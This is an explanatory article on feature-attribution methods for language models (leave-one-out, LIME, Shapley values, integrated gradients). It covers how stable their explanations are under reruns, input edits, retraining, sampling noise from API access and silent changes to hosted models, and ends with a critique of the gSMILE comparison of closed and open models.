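# Stability of feature attribution explanations across closed and open language models

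## Feature attribution and the ways an explanation can vary

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input (a word, a sentence, a patch of an image) for how much it influenced that output. For a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, the result is usually a list of words with their scores. For example, if a model labels a film review "positive", the word "superb" might get the highest score.

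People use such lists to check whether a model reached its answer for an acceptable reason. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words that mattered most for one of its answers included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. US law also requires creditors to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes. The paper studies one bank's proposal to pick those reasons with an attribution method.

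An explanation that serves these purposes should be stable, meaning that it changes little when something that should not matter changes. That change could be a second run of the same analysis, a synonym in the input, a retrained model or a different model, so a claim of stability means little unless the reader knows what varied.

### Five ways to score a word

The simplest method, leave-one-out attribution, is to delete one word, run the model again and record how the output changes. If f(x) is the probability the model assigns to its answer on text x, the score of word w is f(x) − f(x without w). Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to film reviews and found that some words had negative scores, meaning that removing them improved the model's answer. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy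 of the summer". The method handles redundancy poorly. If either of two words is enough to secure the label, deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of the input, each with a random subset of the words deleted. It gets the model's output f(z) for each copy z, then fits a linear model g with one coefficient per word, and these coefficients are the scores. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies, where the weight π(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different scores.

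Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output f when that word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words to an empty text. For M words, that is the sum, over every set S of the other words, of |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [f(S with the word) − f(S)]. Two redundant words get half the credit each, since each comes first in half the orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. The exact sum requires the model's output for every subset of the words, which means 64 subsets for a six-word text and over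 a million for twenty words. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP family of methods therefore estimates the sum, and one variant does so with a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

Gradient methods replace deletion with calculus. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one nudged an input value slightly; for text, the values are the numbers in the vector that stands for each word. A plain gradient can miss an important feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case with one input, where the output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the only reason the output is not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts at a neutral baseline x′ (for text, it could be a vector of zeros), moves in a straight line to the actual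 input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, but methods can divide that difference among the inputs in different ways. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which change from (0, 0) at the baseline to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole difference to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

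Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, compute attention weights as a normal part of processing text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), these weights set how much information flows in from each of the others. Some researchers use the weights directly as importance scores, though researchers dispute whether attention explains anything.

### What each method needs from the model

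Gradients and attention weights are inside the model, so computing them requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The deletion methods need only outputs, and they work best when the output is a probability. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, usually as a log-probability. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an undated newsletter post, gives an example in which the text is "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and one model gives the next token "No" a log-probability of about −1.018, or a probability of roughly 36%. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values can all measure how that probability changes when words are deleted.

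The number is often unavailable. Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, a service that accepts text and returns text, and providers differ in what else they return. When the post appeared, GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens.

When a model returns only text, an analyst can treat the answer as a plain yes or no, which LIME accepts, but a deletion then registers only if it changes the answer. The analyst can also ask the model to write down its confidence. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues did this in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), using ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. The model wrote round numbers like 0.8 and 0.9, which rarely changed when a word was removed. Leave-one-out scores were exactly zero for 82.6% of words when the prompt asked for word scores before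 the verdict, and for 54.5% when it asked for the verdict first. So many ties make much of the ranking below the top few words arbitrary. If the service picks its answers partly at random, even an unchanged input can return a different number.

In the same reply, ChatGPT also wrote its own importance scores for the words. These scores did about as well as leave-one-out and LIME on tests of faithfulness, but differed from both. They are text that the model generated about its answer, whereas the other methods measure how the answer responds to a change in the input.

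| What the analyst can see | What the analyst can compute |
|---|---|
| Text only | Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values on a yes/no answer or a written confidence; coarse, with many ties |
| Text and output probabilities | The same three methods at full resolution |
| Weights | All of the above, plus gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights |

These levels of access are separate from whether a model is closed or open. A model is closed if its developer has not published the weights, but an analyst can have API-only access to any model. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider may see exactly what a closed model's customers see, while the closed model's own developer can compute any gradient. So if integrated gradients on an open model look steadier than LIME on a closed one, the difference could just as easily come from the method or the coarseness of the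 numbers as from the models.

The sampling budget can also confound comparisons between closed and open models. The standard LIME software makes 5,000 altered copies of each input. Huang and colleagues, who had to call a paid API for each copy, cut this to an average of 183, and an explanation still took about 20 minutes. Using fewer copies increases the random variation in LIME's scores, regardless of the model.

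### One review, edited twice

In an invented example, a model gives the review "Slow start, superb acting, moving finale" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.60, so "superb" scores 0.30. Removing "slow" instead raises it to 0.94, so "slow" scores −0.04.

If we change "finale" to "ending" in the original review, the model rates it at 0.88. If we instead change "start" to "opening", the model rates it at 0.91. Each pair of columns below shows the probability with a word removed, then that word's leave-one-out score.

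| Word | Original: without | Score | "Ending": without | Score | "Opening": without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| start / opening | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| moving | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| finale / ending | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

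How stable is the explanation? Three common measures give three answers.

A top-word flip depends only on which word ranks first. In the "ending" version, "moving" overtakes "superb", which is a flip, while in the "opening" version "superb" stays first. The flip rate is the share of inputs with a flip.

The Jaccard index of two sets of words is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. The top three words in the original are "superb", "moving" and "acting". The "ending" version has the same three in a different order, so its index with the original is 3/3 = 1. In the "opening" version, "finale" replaces "acting", so the two sets share two of four words and the index is 0.5.

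Correlation uses all six scores. To calculate it, we subtract each list's average (0.11 in all three lists) from its scores, multiply the two versions' differences for each word, and add up the products. We then divide that total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The "ending" version gives 0.1036/√(0.1036 × 0.1058), or 0.99. The "opening" version gives 0.1035/0.1036, or 0.999.

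| Edit | Top word flips? | Jaccard, top three | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "finale" to "ending" | yes | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| "start" to "opening" | no | 0.5 | 0.999 |

The top word flips only under the first edit, the Jaccard index falls only under the second, and the correlation between scores shows little change under either. The rank correlation is 0.94 for both edits, so it cannot distinguish them. A flip depends on the gap between the first and second scores, which is only 0.02 here, while the Jaccard index depends on the gap between the third and fourth, which is 0.01. The score correlation depends mostly on the two largest scores, which barely move. The choice of measure depends on what the reader will see. The flip matters if an interface highlights one word, and the Jaccard index matters more if a lender has to list a fixed number of reasons.

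In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) used LIME to explain how DistilBERT, a small language model, diagnosed a patient's complaint about heartburn. Changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" kept "heartburn" as the top-ranked word but changed the order of the words below it. The similarity score for the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, where 1 means identical, depending on which of nine versions of the common similarity measures was used.

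Burger and colleagues also searched for edits that would bring the similarity down to 50%, running a separate search for each measure. On the symptom descriptions, the search succeeded every time under a strict measure of rank order but only 2% of the time under a weighted form of Jaccard, so a stability figure is nearly uninterpretable unless the measure is reported with it. The results are harsh partly because "vomit" and "puked" are treated as unrelated words, and Burger and colleagues propose partial credit for synonyms. The review example gives full credit by pairing "finale" with "ending".

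### Four separate questions

Even with the measure settled, "is this explanation stable?" can mean at least four things:

- Does it stay the same if one runs the same model on the same input again?
- Does it stay the same if one edits the input slightly and keeps the model?
- Does it stay the same if one retrains the same architecture on the same data with a new random seed?
- Does it stay the same if one switches to a different model?

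Rerunning an explanation mostly tests the explanation method. If a model has fixed weights and no randomness in its output, leave-one-out returns the same scores every time. LIME's scores vary because it samples randomly, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) supports them with a simulation showing that the equations LIME solves are well conditioned, meaning that small changes in the inputs do not cause large changes in the results. Burger and colleagues, however, attribute the near-perfect success of their attacks under the strict rank measure to LIME's own sampling. Both could be right, since small changes in scores can still change their ranking.

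A rerun also has to keep the settings fixed. *GLIME* (2023) varied LIME's reference, the stand-in for the features LIME removes, and the average Jaccard index for the single top feature stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. When each set contains one feature, the index is either 1 or 0, so the top feature differed in over 30% of comparisons. More sampling does not remove this disagreement, because changing the reference changes the quantity LIME is estimating.

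Editing the input can change the model's behaviour, and the explanation may change as a result. A standard measure of stability is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among nearby inputs that get the same label. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a model can reach the same label through different computations. In a small network they trained, some slightly shifted inputs kept their label while the network's internal representation of them came to resemble that of the other class. A good explanation should change for such inputs. They suggest dividing by the change in the model's internal representation or output scores, rather than the change in the input.

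The objection applies to the film review. Leave-one-out adds no noise of its own, so when "moving" overtook "superb", the model's response to deletions had changed. The choice between calling the explanation unstable and calling the model overly sensitive is partly one of wording, but the two problems would need different remedies.

Some scores with "stability" in the name measure something looser than the stability of a single explanation. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, average the similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of texts that share a label. For the language model BERT on film-review sentences, the average fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after they replaced some words with synonyms, a statistically significant drop. Because each pair consists of two different reviews,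 not one review before and after an edit, the low starting value is unsurprising and the drop does not show how much any single explanation changed.

Retraining raises a harder problem because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, so two seeds can produce networks with different weights and much the same accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if two networks compute exactly the same function, their attributions should be identical. Integrated gradients guarantees this, unlike some older methods. In practice, though, two networks can agree on nearly every label without computing the same function. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) finds that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, different explanations for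 two such models mean the explanation method has failed. Without it, the explanations may differ because the models reason differently, which is often the more natural reading.

Explanations should change somewhat when the model changes. Li and colleagues trained three recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on the same film reviews. The importance of "greatest" was 9.46 in the most elaborate network, 5.59 in the middle one and 0.74 in the simplest. For "disaster" the figures were 3.73, 3.36 and 0.02. "Masterpiece" was the most important word in two of the networks and came tenth in the third. The networks also differed in accuracy (53%, 50% and 45% on a task with five grades of sentiment). They may have disagreed partly because the better ones had learned more about which words carry sentiment, and that would hardly be a defect in the explanations.

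A result on one of these questions does not answer the others. The leave-one-out scores in the film example would be identical on every rerun, but replacing one word with a synonym changed which word scored highest. A model's explanations may also stay the same under any number of synonym substitutions, yet be quite different after retraining.

### Stable, faithful and plausible explanations

A method that always highlights the first word of the text is useless, yet it is perfectly stable under reruns, retraining, changes of model, and any edit that leaves the first word alone. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) shows formally that if explanations are scored by how little they change when the input changes slightly, a constant explanation gets the best possible score. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and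 colleagues, 2019) notes the same loophole for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ to get another result.

The first-word method lacks faithfulness, which is the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people consider the relevant evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

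Stability is more useful for detecting unfaithful explanations than for confirming faithful ones. If a model treats two inputs alike but the explanations differ, at least one explanation is probably wrong, whereas explanations that agree may both be wrong. Still, stability and faithfulness can be improved together, up to a point. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging explanations over small variations of the input made them more stable and more faithful in most cases.

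Faithfulness is itself hard to define, as the film review shows. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the highlighted words, and a larger drop in probability indicates a better explanation. Another, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words, and a smaller drop indicates a better explanation. Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.30 and removing "moving" lowers it by 0.28, so "superb" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Now suppose (again inventing the numbers) that the probability is 0.70 when the model sees only "superb" and 0.80 when it sees only "moving". The drops from 0.90 are 0.20 and 0.10, so "moving" is better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three accepted measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness leaves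 several choices open, and only the purpose of a particular explanation can justify how they are made.

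## How access through an API adds noise to attributions

The scores in the film-review example came from exact probabilities. Analysts with API-only access often see only the model's answers, which the model picks partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 1, the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. Deletion methods subtract one output from another, so they attribute any random variation between calls to the deleted word.

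### Shapley values from sampled answers

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what random answers do to the guarantees of the Shapley value, which assume that the same input always gives the same output. They consider three of its axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on an empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset of the others get the same score.
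- Null player: a feature that never changes the output scores zero.

Efficiency fails if the program queries the model afresh each time the formula calls for an output. With only two words, a and b, the scores are:

score(a) = ½[f(a) − f(empty)] + ½[f(a, b) − f(b)]

score(b) = ½[f(b) − f(empty)] + ½[f(a, b) − f(a)]

When the two lines are added, f(a) and f(b) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave f(a, b) − f(empty). But if the first query for f(a) returns 0.7 and the second returns 0.5, the f(a) terms leave an extra 0.1 in the sum that isn't due to either word.

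Symmetry and null player hold only in a limited sense. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero if every measured effect of adding it is zero, but they do not suggest that this is likely. With sampled answers, an irrelevant word will usually show small effects by chance and get a non-zero score. Over many runs, those scores and the residue in the total average out to zero, so fresh sampling makes Shapley values noisy without biasing them.

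Caching restores the efficiency property. The program queries each subset once and reuses the stored result wherever the formula needs it, so the terms that should cancel do. Caching also saves money by reducing the calls needed for ten features from 10,240 with fresh sampling to 1,024.

However, caching does not reduce the noise in any single score. The formula for one feature uses each subset exactly once, so it has no repeated answers to reuse, and the score varies between runs as much as before. Caching only links the errors of different features so that the scores add up to the right total. An irrelevant word still gets a non-zero score, because the stored answers with and without it are separate random draws. If the analyst empties the cache and starts again, the new scores will differ from the old ones but still add up correctly. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the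 model is less random than it is.

They also ran an experiment with gpt-4.1-mini at temperature 0.2. The prompts listed a hypothetical patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, with each symptom treated as a feature. For every subset of symptoms, they measured how similar the model's answer was to its answer on the full list, using the cosine similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). They then compared Shapley values from fresh sampling with three methods that take less computation. One of these, the sliding window, computes Shapley values within groups of three neighbouring symptoms and keeps all the others in the prompt.

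| Method | Calls for ten features | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh sampling | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, cached | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | yes | yes |

As the number of symptoms varied, similarity to the fresh scores was steadiest for the cached scores, less steady for the sliding window, and fluctuated notably for leave-one-out. This is a weaker test of caching than it appears, because cached and fresh Shapley values have the same long-run average. They differ only by sampling noise, so comparing them amounts to running one method twice. For the other two methods, the difference from the fresh scores combines noise with a real difference in what they measure.

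### How large the noise is

Suppose an analyst asks a model m times whether a review is positive and uses the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of the probability p. A single answer counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging m independent answers divides that by m. A leave-one-out score subtracts one such estimate from another, and the variances add:

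variance of the score = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/m

Suppose removing a word lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.85. With 20 answers per query, the estimated score has a variance of (0.09 + 0.1275)/20, or about 0.011, and a standard deviation of about 0.10, twice the true effect of 0.05. The estimated score will be zero or negative about 41% of the time. To make the effect as large as two standard deviations, the analyst needs 0.2175/0.025² answers, or about 350, for each version of the text.

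Rankings can need far more answers. In the film review, removing "superb" left a probability of 0.60 and removing "moving" left 0.62. With 20 answers per query, the measured gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, while the true gap is only 0.02. Ties aside, "moving" would rank above "superb" in about 45% of runs, so two runs would rank the words differently roughly half the time. That is a flip rate near 50% with no change to the model or the review. The true gap would equal two standard deviations only with about 4,800 answers per query.

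Shapley values spread the noise over many subsets, but they also need more calls. If each method uses about 1,280 answers for a six-word text, Shapley values use 20 for each of 64 subsets, and leave-one-out uses 183 for each of seven texts. In the worst case, with every probability at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.042 for Shapley values and 0.052 for leave-one-out. At this length, the number of answers matters more than the choice between the two methods.

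Lowering the temperature reduces the noise, but it also changes the quantity being measured. With two possible answers, temperature T raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power 1/T. At T = 0.2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.99998 and 0.85 becomes 0.9998, so the drop of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.00015. At T = 0 the drop disappears, so the scores would be very stable but nearly all zero.

If the API returns exact log-probabilities, there is no sampling noise, because the analyst reads p directly. Some methods also need the whole distribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that is the logarithm of the response's probability given the prompt divided by its probability when one prompt token is unknown. The second probability is an average over every vocabulary token that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely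 each is in that position. Shilpika and colleagues note that the necessary numbers are easy to get from a locally run model, as opposed to one behind a vendor's API.

### When a model also scores the answers

Attributing a paragraph of output requires first turning it into a number, and that step can add its own noise. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) divides credit for an AI-written summary among the product reviews behind it. GPT-4o writes a summary from a subset of the reviews, then in a separate call scores it from 0 to 10 for how well it covers the product's key characteristics.

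To separate the noise in generating summaries from the noise in scoring them, one experiment used five queries with five reviews each, with three summaries generated for every subset of reviews and each summary scored three times. The scores for a subset had an average variance of 0.2457, of which 53% came from differences between summaries and 47% from differences between scores for the same summary. This split somewhat understates the scoring noise, because each summary's average rests on only three scores and a third of the scoring variance is therefore counted in the summaries' share. Correcting for that lowers the summaries' share to about 44%.

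Scoring the same summary repeatedly can remove only about half the noise. Ye and Yoganarasimhan scored each summary four times in their main analysis, which by their figures leaves about 65% of the variance. Four separate summaries, scored once each, would leave 25%, but summaries cost more than scores because they are longer. Exact Shapley values for eight reviews already required 255 summaries and cost about $1.30 per query.

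They also measured the variance of the Shapley values themselves, for one query with four reviews. Scoring three times instead of once cut it from 0.158 to 0.079. With two scorings per summary, adding a second summary cut it from 0.151 to 0.032. That second drop, of almost four-fifths, is suspiciously large, since doubling the number of independent summaries should halve the variance. They repeated each configuration only six times, so these variances are rough estimates.

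### What the server adds

Providers that return log-probabilities usually return only a few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Azure and Fireworks returned them for the five most likely tokens, xAI for eight and the rest for twenty. The models included the GPT-4.1 series, xAI's models and several open-weight families, among them Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

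Those counts date from 2025 and do not cover models released since. The rules can also change abruptly. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Analysts who plan to rely on log-probabilities should therefore first test the endpoint they will use.

When a deletion pushes the original answer off the API's short list of probabilities, the analyst knows only that the answer's probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. If that lowest probability is 0.02 and the answer started at 0.90, the score lies between 0.88 and 0.90, which is precise enough for most purposes. On a logarithmic scale such as log-odds, however, the score has no upper limit.

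The log-probabilities that an API does return also vary slightly between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the usual software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one user's output depends slightly on how busy the server is. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives a second cause, mixture-of-experts routing, in which each token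 passes through only some parts of the network.

These differences are tiny, but they can add up over a long answer. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model.

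How much this matters for attribution depends on the output. Whole paragraphs, like the diagnoses in llmSHAP, can diverge at many points, and agents can diverge at even more because they take many steps to finish a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation in its benchmark results, and in one case the spread rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. Averages over many items can hide this variation. In the physics study, when DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers with the correct solution in front of it, its average error stayed between 0.110 and 0.112 across temperatures from 0 to 0.8. But an attribution explains a single output, so a steady average is weak evidence that attributions will be stable.

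A one-word label is safer, unless two labels are nearly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched for very short prompts whose first output token varied between identical requests at temperature 0, and found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). Deleting a word from an input can create a near-tie between labels. If the analyst sees only the labels, that word's attribution score can then be 1 on one run and 0 on the next.

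### Silent updates and altered copies

Repeating the calls and averaging helps only if the model stays the same throughout. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes that providers had not announced. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Two of the providers they contacted said they could not share details, and one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

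Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates also differed. The endpoints that OpenAI and xAI ran for their own models had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of observation, while all the others had 36 in 33.1 years. In this sample, closed models served by their own developers changed less often than open models served by third-party hosts.

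A change to an endpoint can replace the model entirely. In their 2026 follow-up, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirms that one of these changes sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, which is twice the size. Anyone partway through a set of attributions at the time would have finished it on the new model under the old name.

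Hosts can also serve different versions of the same open weights at the same time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from 31 commercial Llama endpoints with text from the weights that Meta had published, and found detectable differences at 11 of them. Common reasons include quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money), watermarks and faulty settings. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any change that would alter the output. By the paper's distance measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results come from the summer of 2024 and should not count against any provider today, but they show that the name "Llama 3 8B" does not fully specify a model without the host's name.

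### Which variation belongs to the model

Sampling noise and short lists of log-probabilities come from using an API, and someone who runs the same weights locally has neither problem. Rounding differences come from the serving software. A local copy of an open model also has them by default, but its owner can remove them by accepting slower inference. Silent updates and altered copies occur when someone else hosts the model. Downloading the weights solves both problems, but this is possible only for open-weight models. Users of a closed model can watch for changes but cannot keep an old version.

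How a model's output probabilities change when a word is removed from the input is a property of the model. If its answers are long, the variation among sampled answers is also a property of the model, at least at the temperature users get. Researchers who want to explain how the system usually behaves can average over this variation, but they should report the spread as well.

The noise added by API access also depends on the model, because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. Suppose deleting a word lowers the probability of an answer by 0.05. With 20 answers per query, the estimated drop has a standard deviation of 0.06 if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.94, but 0.16 if it falls from 0.55 to 0.50. If two models respond equally to every deletion, the more confident model's attributions will therefore look more stable through an API. This could distort any comparison based on repeated sampling,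 including one between closed and open models.

An analyst can use an open-weight model to measure directly how much stability attributions lose under API access. The analyst can compute attributions from the model's exact probabilities, then simulate API access by recomputing them from 20 sampled answers per query. The weights, inputs and method stay the same, so any loss of stability comes from using samples instead of exact probabilities.

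## GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1 under one explainer

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, used one method to score the words in prompts for two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 had the most stable explanations both when they edited the prompt and when they repeated the same analysis, while Llama had the least stable explanations in the repeated runs. These results cannot show that closed models have more stable explanations than open ones.

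### How gSMILE scores a prompt

gSMILE adapts LIME to models that return only text. It needs no probabilities, because it explains how far the whole answer moves when the prompt changes:

1. Make altered copies of the prompt by keeping some words and deleting others.
2. Send the original and every copy to the model, and measure the distance Δ between each copy's answer and the original answer.
3. Measure the distance δ between each copy and the original prompt, and give the copy a weight w = exp(−(δ/σ)²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
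4. Fit a weighted linear model, as LIME does, to predict Δ from which words the copy keeps, and use its coefficients as the word scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing "define" from the prompt "Define happiness" changes the answer by 0.1, removing "happiness" changes it by 0.5, and removing both changes it by 0.6. The linear model is then 0.6 − 0.1 × (1 if "define" is kept) − 0.5 × (1 if "happiness" is kept), so "happiness" matters five times as much as "define". This model fits every copy exactly, so the weights on the copies make no difference. In seminar slides comparing the two methods, Aslansefat (2025) keeps LIME's weights and linear regression and adds a statistical distance.

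That distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For texts, each word is a small pile at its embedding. The distance is the minimum of Σ T(k, l) × d(k, l), where T(k, l) is the share of the text moved from word k to word l and d(k, l) is how far apart the two words are. Changing "life means happiness" to "life means joy" moves a third of the text, so if "happiness" and "joy" are 0.6 apart, the texts are 0.2 apart. Word order doesn't affect the distance, so it is zero between "work gives life meaning" and "life gives work meaning".

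The paper's theory compares the full distributions of answers that a model could give to two prompts, but the procedure generates only one answer per prompt. Any chance difference in wording therefore counts as an effect of the deleted words, much as sampling noise does with yes/no answers. Every distance also depends on the single answer to the original prompt, so if that answer is unusual, it affects all the scores.

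Dehghani and colleagues also describe a filter that discards a copy if its shift is indistinguishable from chance in a statistical test based on 100,000 random resamplings. This step is questionable because a copy whose answer barely shifts is evidence that the missing words do not matter, and the filter would remove that evidence.

### Three asterisks at the end of the prompt

In the first stability test, Dehghani and colleagues scored ten prompts, made a trivial edit to each and scored them again. The edit added "\*\*\*" to the end of each prompt, according to *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis covering the same experiments. In the second test, they analyzed one unedited prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", ten times, with 64 altered copies per run.

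| Model | Weights | Average Jaccard index after the edit | Standard deviation of word scores over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 0.62 | 0.0046 |
| Claude 2.1 | closed | 0.44 | 0.0331 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 0.45 | 0.0663 |

If the two explanations of a prompt highlight the same number of words, a Jaccard index of 0.62 means they have about 77% of those words in common, and 0.45 means about 62%. But the Jaccard index compares sets, and gSMILE produces scores. Dehghani gives no rule for which words go in each set, and that choice could change the results considerably.

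Ten prompts is also a very small sample. If the sets were the top three words, swapping one word in one prompt would lower that prompt's index from 1 to 0.5 and the average by 0.05. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama would amount to one swapped word in each of three or four prompts. The gap of 0.01 between Llama and Claude would be smaller than the effect of any single swap.

A more basic problem is that each index compares two separate runs of the explainer, so it includes any variation that would have occurred without the asterisks. The test has no control, such as the Jaccard index between two runs on the same unedited prompt. The repeated runs cannot serve as this control because Dehghani and colleagues summarised them with a different measure and used only one prompt.

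The ranking may partly reflect variation between identical runs. Claude's and Llama's scores changed noticeably between such runs, so the asterisks may have contributed little to their low indices. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed. If that holds for the other prompts, and the second analysis deleted the same combinations of words, then most of GPT-3.5's drop from 1 to 0.62 is a response to the asterisks. GPT-3.5 could even be the most sensitive of the three to the edit itself.

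### Where the variation between runs comes from

"What is the meaning of life?" has six words. Each can be kept or deleted, so there are 2⁶ = 64 versions, counting the full prompt and the empty one. A run with 64 copies could therefore use every version exactly once. Every run would then use the same copies, so all the variation between runs would come from the models' answers.

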